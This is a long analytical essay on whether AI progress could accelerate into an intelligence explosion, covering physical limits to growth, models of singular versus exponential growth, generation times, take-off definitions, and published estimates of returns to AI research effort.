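If the world economy grows at 2 per cent a year, it doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

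Karnofsky reports in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* that some readers objected that people could keep creating more value without using more material. That is a fair point, since economic value isn't a physical quantity and no law of physics limits it. But an economy that produced several times the value of today's world economy for every atom would be so different from ours that it would hardly count as a continuation of present growth. Energy use does have a physical limit, and Karnofsky cites a calculation that if it grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

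On a Stapledonian time scale, these limits are very tight. A factor of 10^70 is only about 232 doublings. Spread over a billion years, that is one doubling about every four million years. Even at the growth rate of Hanson's foragers, one doubling every 224,000 years, the economy would reach the limit in about fifty million years. Access to a hundred billion more galaxies of the same size would allow only another 37 doublings. A civilisation that lasts a billion years can therefore grow as we do now for only a tiny fraction of that time.

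Karnofsky sees three main alternatives. Growth could slow and stop, it could accelerate until it meets the limits, or a catastrophe could make civilisation collapse. The limits constrain an explosion too, since an economy that doubled every year would reach them in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in about twenty. Only repeated collapses would allow many more centuries of rapid growth, because growth could restart from a lower level after each one. Stapledon's Fourteenth Men go through such a cycle, repeatedly rising from savagery and falling back for three hundred million years.

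The argument gives no reason to expect an explosion rather than one of the other outcomes, and its deadline for the end of growth is very distant. Growth could continue at 2 per cent for another three centuries and then fade without breaking any limit. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, mentions readers who asked him to call back in a few thousand years. They were right that the question is not urgent, but anyone who wants to imagine the next billion years still has to decide how the present growth ends.

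### Is it too much of a coincidence?

Many people distrust all of this because it seems to place us in the most dramatic few decades of a civilisation that may last for millions of years, which would be quite a coincidence. MacAskill, a philosopher, made an argument of this kind in a post called *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* and developed it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022). He was asking whether people can do more good by spending their resources now than people at any other time could. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to spend or save, because a dollar invested at 5 per cent a year becomes $17,000 in 200 years, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

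MacAskill gave two reasons to doubt that we live at the hinge of history. First, we should reason as if we were a random sample of all people, past and future. That makes our chance of living in the most influential period tiny, and he thought the evidence too weak to overcome it. Second, our ability to influence events has been growing, so we should expect later generations to have more influence than we do. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and found the definition of influence ambiguous.

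MacAskill was writing about influence, which is a separate question from speed, since a transition could take two years and still leave almost nobody able to affect how it turned out. The low starting probability is also easier to overcome than it sounds. The odds against any given lottery ticket are many millions to one, yet a newspaper report of the winning number is normally enough to convince us. Economic growth provides some evidence of this kind. Under Karnofsky's limit, growth could continue at the present pace for only about 82 more centuries, unless there are collapses in between, so we already know that our century is among the fastest-growing there will ever be. Christiano wrote that the long record led him to mostly dismiss the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't.

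MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. An interview with him by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history", and he now thinks we are entering one of the most critical periods in history. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

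The coincidence also comes largely from assuming a very long future. If civilisation lasts a billion years, everyone alive today lives in roughly the first hundred-thousandth of it, whether or not machines ever transform anything. Anyone who takes Stapledonian time scales seriously has therefore already accepted that we live at an extraordinary time. The objection is then only a good reason to ask for specific evidence about AI, because most decades, even in an unusual century, will not contain an explosion.

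## Kinds of accelerating growth and the time each round takes

The curves that Kremer and Roodman fitted to history become infinite at a finite date, and so do many models of AI systems improving AI systems. Hardly anyone expects a real machine to become infinitely capable, but this doesn't rule out an explosion. Growth can be much faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and a process that always stays finite can still transform AI within a few years.

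### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Let A stand for how good AI systems are. Recent models mostly use algorithmic efficiency for this, since it is easier to measure than intelligence. The standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^s

The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant, and s is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly past progress speeds up further progress. If s is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If s is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If s is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With s = 2, as in Kremer's model of population, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Growth like this, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is called singular.

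In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how the time at which A becomes infinite depends on the exponent s. He set s = 1 + 1/n and found that A, starting from 1, follows the curve (n/(n − t))^n, which is infinite at t = n. If t is in years, A starts out growing at a pace that would multiply it by about 2.7 in a year. It becomes infinite after one year with s = 2, ten years with s = 1.1, and a century with s = 1.01. In the last case, A would be about 38,000 times its starting value after ten years, compared with 22,000 times under plain exponential growth, so anyone with rough data could easily mistake one for the other.

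In this family of equations, everything faster than exponential is singular. That is a peculiarity of raising A to a power, as another equation shows:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. It reaches 2^10 after 2.3 years, 2^100 after 4.6 and 2^1000 after 6.9. This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord's general test for equations of this type is to add up the time that each small gain in A takes as A rises to infinity. Growth is singular only if the total is finite.

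*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed. Speed then becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the second assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. Speed still became infinite at a finite date when it rose only with the square of knowledge, but growth was exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge. Four years later he found that if speed follows x(1 + log x), where x is knowledge, growth is faster than exponential but stays finite at every finite date. If the logarithm is squared, growth again becomes infinite at a finite date.

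Ray Kurzweil preferred the in-between formula. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he argued that a network of n users is worth about n × log n, because each user gains a little from every new one, and that knowledge should grow in the same way. He also found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". He derived double exponential growth another way too, by assuming that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially on their own. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Sandberg asked why those resources wouldn't also depend on knowledge, since better technology makes an economy richer. Any such feedback makes Kurzweil's equations singular again.

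Like Ord, Sandberg thought it a mistake to reject an equation because it contains an infinity. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take these to mark where the theory stops applying. That seems right, and it considerably weakens Kurzweil's second argument.

### Improvement comes in rounds

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain instantly sped up the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because each new system must be designed, tested and trained before it can work on the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and his main result is that whether singular growth is possible depends on this time.

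He compares the process to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder because it goes round a loop. If the two are thirty metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second. The volume rises in steps, although we hear a continuous howl. In AI research, a step may last months.

Growth in steps can be very different from continuous growth. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If it grows in yearly rounds instead, with each round adding A² to A, it reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, at the end of the fifth year, about 3.3 million. A still grows very fast, but it never becomes infinite.

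Ord's argument goes like this:

1. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds.
2. To reach infinity by some date, A would therefore need infinitely many rounds before that date.
3. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit.
4. So the rounds must get shorter and shorter, approaching zero fast enough for all their lengths to add up to a finite total.
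5. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed level, or A would approach a ceiling instead.

He proves that growth is singular exactly when the lengths sum to a finite number and the gains sum to infinity. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

The two requirements are independent, so growth can be singular without being fast. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time has no limit, and growth is never singular even if each round multiplies A by an astronomical number. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is about a hundred years, and growth is singular even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. Yet the first million rounds take 14.4 years in the first case and 13.5 in the second, where they raise A by only about 14 units.

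The generation time is also easy to confuse with the doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds, A triples in the second round and grows sevenfold in the third, so its doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without the infinity

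The neatest case of shrinking rounds has computers taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers are programs, so they now run twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Infinitely many doublings are over by the end of the fourth year.

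This is Ord's simplified version of a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the price of computing halves every four years, and that it would fall faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. His calculation starts when ten thousand machines, each matching a human brain, would cost $100 million, which he expected in about 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year on such machines, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortened this to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthened it to 21.5 years.

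Most of the growth in this model comes at the end. With $10 million a year, the community of computer scientists takes nearly ten years to grow to ten times its original size, about one more year to reach a hundred times, and then only about five weeks to reach a thousand times. Solomonoff didn't believe the final stretch would happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate a breakdown of the equations, and forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

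Now put a floor under the simplified example, so that no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and capability is 16 times higher after 3.75 years. From then on there are four doublings a year, so capability multiplies by 16 each year. The infinity has gone, but growth is still extremely fast. A millionfold improvement takes about twenty doublings, and the time it takes depends on the floor:

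| Shortest possible doubling | Time to a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|
| No limit | Just under 4 years |
| 1 month | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 7.75 years |
| 1 year | 21 years |
| 2 years (no speed-up at all) | 40 years |

If every round takes at least three months, the millionfold improvement arrives less than four years later than it would with no minimum. Being sure that nothing real can become infinite therefore rules out very little. The length of the minimum matters much more, since a minimum of one year would turn a transition of years into one of decades.

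The example also makes other assumptions that favor fast growth. Ord points out that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in chips has taken more and more researchers and money, and that nobody can build a new generation of chips arbitrarily quickly. The table also assumes that every round doubles capability. If each round after the fourth added only as much as the fourth did, capability a year later would be 48 times its starting value instead of 256. How long each round takes is a separate question from whether gains shrink as ideas become harder to find.

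### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but a better scaffold around an unchanged model can help only so much. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips could take decades.

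Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through four phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at a roughly constant rate. As AI systems take over the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it slows and levels off. The third phase depends on each round improving A by a constant percentage, which he considers plausible but does not try to prove.

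In this account, growth accelerates only while it moves from one steady rate to another. This resembles one of Hanson's jumps between growth modes more than Kremer's smooth curve. Most of the improvement may come after the acceleration has ended. In the example with a three-month floor, capability rises 16-fold in the first 3.75 years and more than 60,000-fold in the next four.

Growth levels off at the first limit it reaches. Intelligence itself may have limits, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. There may also be a limit to how much intelligence given resources can produce, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Silicon chips could stop improving long before they reach the limits of physics, and so could neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI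 systems. Training data may lack information about whole areas of life, particularly things people rarely write down. The process might also stall even earlier because of some weakness in the system that started it.

People who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes consider only the first of these and assume that the result would be nearly omniscient. Stapledon was more careful, and had his Great Brains reach a limit that greater size alone couldn't overcome.

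A low ceiling makes a transition less dramatic without slowing it. If the three-month example stopped at a thousandfold improvement, it would be over in 5.25 years. Sandberg describes a view on which the singularity is just the middle of such an S-curve, a historically very brief passage from almost no technology to nearly all of it.

### What exactly is growing?

So far A has been a quantity with an agreed measure. Intelligence has no such measure, and Ord warns that the shape of its growth curve can depend on the scale chosen. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of players. But Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so if those odds are the measure of strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Asking which curve is the real one makes sense only if there is a reason to prefer one of the scales.

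Singular growth is less sensitive to this. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But not all scales are related in this way. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its test score only rises from 99.9 per cent to 100. Ord thinks that the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, is somewhat like the time between failures. It is based on how long people take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one range of computer tasks, but the system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

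Strictly speaking, a model in which algorithmic efficiency explodes only describes getting the same work from less computing power. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend their research time on becoming more intelligent. But he accepts that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of system good at work that nobody knows how to grade.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the narrow capabilities that help AI research separately from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI systems could keep getting better at making training cheaper while improving much more slowly at running a business.

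They also describe growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. If training a system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by no more than half, however efficient that process becomes. Progress would then stall unless AI started to improve the other process too.

A few months of rising growth rates are evidence of acceleration, but they aren't enough to distinguish a short spurt from the start of a lasting acceleration. If a capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, the pattern could continue without the capability ever becoming infinite, though many people would expect it to. Ord shows that the capability would grow as about e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but always finite.

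### What counts as fast?

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can make predictions. Another was infinite progress, which he noted few people, if any, considered plausible. Writers on AI now tend to use "take-off" instead, but they also disagree about what that means.

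The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Superintelligence*. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He took the rate of improvement to be the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If AI systems supply effort in proportion to A and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Growth is faster if recalcitrance falls.

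Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, which AI Impacts sets beside Bostrom's categories. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The test concerns the order of these doublings, so a "slow" take-off could still be over within a few years. Applying the same ratio to history, AI Impacts estimates that world output has doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

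The test can classify nearly identical histories differently. Suppose human output is constant and AI output is added to it. If AI output triples every year, it goes from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent in four years. Total output roughly doubles in that time and doubles again in the following year, which is right on the boundary between a slow and a fast take-off. If AI output quadruples every year, the same rise takes a little over three years, but the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so the take-off is fast. A comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* also puts the boundary at about threefold growth a year. The commenter gives a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a fast take-off, almost all of it in scenarios close to the boundary.

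Another drawback of using output is that the decisive events may come before they show up in economic growth. In the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant imagines American output doubling in 15 years and then in seven. A cautious observer would conclude that growth had entered a new mode only at the end of the seven-year doubling, and by then the point of no return might have passed.

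In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2023) measured take-off in calendar time, from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that this would take less than three years. When he counted only tasks in AI research, the chance fell to about 30 per cent. Both estimates reflected the same beliefs about the future. They differed because he expected AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so AI progress would already have sped up by the time AI could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks.

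Calling a gradual take-off "slow" can also mislead. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that a gradual take-off can be ahead of a sudden one at every moment. If two worlds reach the same level of AI on the same day, the one with the gradual take-off will have had better AI until then, and its people will have seen large changes sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues have the strictest definition, reserving "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the possibility that mainly interests them, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. The distinction is useful in mathematics, but combined with Ord's theorem, their definition means that any minimum generation time, even one second, rules out an intelligence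 explosion.

Suppose everyone agrees on the following history. AI systems take over AI research with a fixed stock of chips. Their capability grows as in the example where each round takes at least three months, and they reach superintelligence after a millionfold improvement. World output grows by 3 per cent a year until then, because businesses are slow to adopt the new systems, and afterwards it doubles in a year.

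| Standard | Verdict on this history |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: years of advances in months or less | An intelligence explosion, since a doubling that once took two years comes to take three months |
| Cunningham and colleagues: infinity in finite time | No intelligence explosion |
| Cunningham and colleagues: self-sustaining acceleration | Yes, but only for the first three and a half years |
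| Bostrom: time from human-level AI to superintelligence | A moderate take-off of 7.75 years |
| Christiano: order of the economic doublings | A fast take-off |

An economist who denies that there will be an intelligence explosion and an engineer who predicts one could both be right, if the economist means only that nothing will become infinite and the engineer means only that research will go ten times as fast. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the growth curve, would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

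To find out whether they really disagree, they would have to compare estimates of how much each round improves the next system, how short a round can get, and where the ceiling is. Nobody outside the leading companies has good figures for the length of a round. Ord suggests that governments could require the companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and the later stage in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers.

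## Whether AI research can outrun diminishing returns

Good's argument depends on each improvement in AI helping enough with the next one. If the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI systems' ability to find them, progress would slow even with machines doing all the research. Philosophers have argued about this in general terms, and more recently economists and forecasters have tried to measure it.

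### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that people could see exactly what they would have to deny to reject it. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

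1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "soon after" could also reasonably mean within years, but he wanted the argument to be conservative. Someone who accepts every premise is therefore committed only to a transition within decades.

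The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

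The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. Suppose each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the newest system is a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer, which Chalmers suggests as a possible mark of superintelligence. But if a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would end up only about 21 per cent above the starting point, even after infinitely many generations. Chalmers raises this possibility himself and thinks it may be the most promising way to resist his argument.

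He also makes the thesis easier to defend by requiring it to hold for only one type of system and a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred. The thesis also doesn't have to be about intelligence. It can be about any ability for which having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they are correlated with it.

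None of this shows how long the process would take, since 49 generations could last 49 years or 49 weeks. On speed, Chalmers argues only that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than brains, so the later steps should be quicker than the first.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

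Some of the disagreement is about duration. Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is a good reason to distinguish exponential growth from an explosion within months, but twenty years is still very short on a Stapledonian time scale.

Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's evidence is stronger. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who helped to bring about the computer even though, as Chalmers describes him, he was only slightly better at design than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing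 computers. This second point matters less if the argument is about research ability instead of intelligence, but one anecdote is still very weak evidence of what would happen after fifty rounds of improvement.

Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, while the last ones are deep and wary. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI systems doesn't help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

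Much of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The paper found that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces, has fallen across many fields. Thorstad highlights semiconductors, where it fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because companies put vastly more labour and money into research. He cites an even steeper decline in medicine, where a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

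But the semiconductor figures also show why harder ideas need not prevent an explosion. Capacity doubled about 21 times in forty-three years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers, as might happen when the researchers are AI systems, progress would have accelerated sharply instead of staying steady. Diminishing returns would prevent an explosion only if ideas got harder to find faster than the research workforce grew.

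Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on the usual measures. The gains look linear partly because of the scales used, since chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that doubling some quantity inside a computer doubles its ability to do research.

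His other objections are that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole process and that physical limits must eventually end it. He is right about the limits, but nobody knows how far above the human level they are.

### The condition for acceleration

An equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995 makes the dispute more precise. Jones used it to describe technology in a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is

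dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The two exponents describe different kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many, because people repeat one another's work and are hard to coordinate.
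- β (beta) reflects how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, their annual percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, growth is always slower than exponential.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. In Ord's model, the amount of AI labour is then L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs the systems. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

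dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute is fixed, everything in front of A is constant. This is the standard equation dA/dt = kA^s again, with

s = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential when s is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. Since β is positive, this is equivalent to r = λ/β being greater than 1. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.6 and s is 1.3, so progress accelerates. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, both r and s are 0.8, and progress slows down.

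The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, a doubling of effort yields two doublings of the AI workforce, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If r is 0.5, it yields only half a doubling, so the next one takes longer. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so r can be estimated from the work of human researchers before AI systems can do the research alone.

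The condition depends on strong assumptions: AI systems do every part of the research, compute is fixed but does not delay experiments, improvements take effect at once (a generation time of zero), and AI labour rises in proportion to A. If AI labour rose only with the square root of A, r would have to be above 2. AI systems do not yet do every part of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration.

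### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) collected evidence from several kinds of software. The most relevant came from the research group Epoch AI, which compared improvements in the efficiency of image recognition with growth in the number of people publishing research on it, and reached a median estimate of 1.4 for r. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

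Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out improvements made after an AI system's main training run, such as better tools, and the new abilities that systems gain besides becoming cheaper. Each of these might double r, so their best guess was between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing quickly during the period studied and the gains might have been smaller without that growth. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are large enough to determine whether AI research outruns diminishing returns.

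Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and its results by existing estimates of how quickly software had improved. Because they had only an average rate of improvement for each field, not a year-by-year record, they started with deliberately broad assumptions about r and used the data to narrow them. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Only language models had a 90 per cent interval entirely above 1, and the interval for reinforcement learning ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

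The newest estimate of r is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) puts it at 1.07, by dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency (0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff at the leading companies (0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year). Tadepalli mainly wanted to measure inference efficiency, which concerns the compute needed to run a system, not to train it. That is the better measure here, because the compute needed to run each AI researcher determines how many a fixed stock of chips can support. But the only direct estimate available, a growth rate of 1.17, came from a small set of models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency. The direct estimate alone would have put r at about 1.4.

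Tadepalli also lists 1.2, the value used in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, citing Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
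| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All five central estimates in the table are above 1, but four of their ranges include values below 1. The estimates are also not independent, because three of them concern computer vision, and an error in measuring research in that field would affect all three.

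Such errors are likely. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas from elsewhere, and language models use a technique that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise the estimate of r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. But Chan and colleagues note that some improvements work well only with a great deal of compute. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore come from more chips, which would make the estimate of r too high for a world where compute is fixed.

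Ho and Whitfill's other method treats OpenAI's staff and computing power as joint inputs, growing at rates of 0.85 and 1.3 a year, with about two-thirds of the weight on compute. Efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year. With staff as the only input, r would be about 1.3, but with both inputs it is about 0.96. Whether AI labour could make up for a lack of extra compute is a separate dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion is far stricter if it could not.

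The evidence slightly favours an r above 1, in my reading of a field where one better dataset could change the answer.

### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

If r is above 1, progress speeds up, but it may do so slowly. Chan and colleagues worked out how long it would take to become ten times as fast. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01:

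1. The growth exponent s is 1 + 1.40 − 1.01, or 1.39, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39.
2. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as at present. Nine doublings, each 76 per cent as long as the last, take about 17 months.

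After roughly a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The weakest part of this calculation is the value of λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is still about right, because the data determine it better than either number alone. But the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

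There is a general formula for this. Let g be the growth rate of A at the start. In the standard equation, the inverse of the growth rate falls by s − 1 every year. For growth to become ten times as fast, the inverse has to fall from 1/g to a tenth of that, which takes

0.9 / ((s − 1) × g) years

If A triples every year at the initial pace, g is about 1.1, and the results are as follows:

| Growth exponent s | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Growth in A by then |
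|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 100-fold |
| 1.1 | 8 years | 10-billion-fold |
| 1.01 | 82 years | 10^100-fold |

These times also depend on the starting pace, and halving g doubles them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months works out to more than sixfold a year. With s at 1.5, the speed-up would take nearly two years at the slower pace and about one year at the faster one.

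The last column of the table is just as important, because the tenfold speed-up happens only if A can grow that much before it reaches a ceiling. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If that is roughly right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning, and the brain's efficiency is unlikely to be the limit. A hundredfold improvement is enough for a tenfold speed-up when s is 1.5. When s is 1.1, the software would have to become ten billion times more efficient on the same chips, and it might well reach a ceiling first, while a 10^100-fold improvement is out of the question.

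If r is only slightly above 1, progress therefore accelerates slowly. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 and λ = 1, progress would take about 15 years to become ten times as fast, and A would have to grow by a factor of about 10^15.

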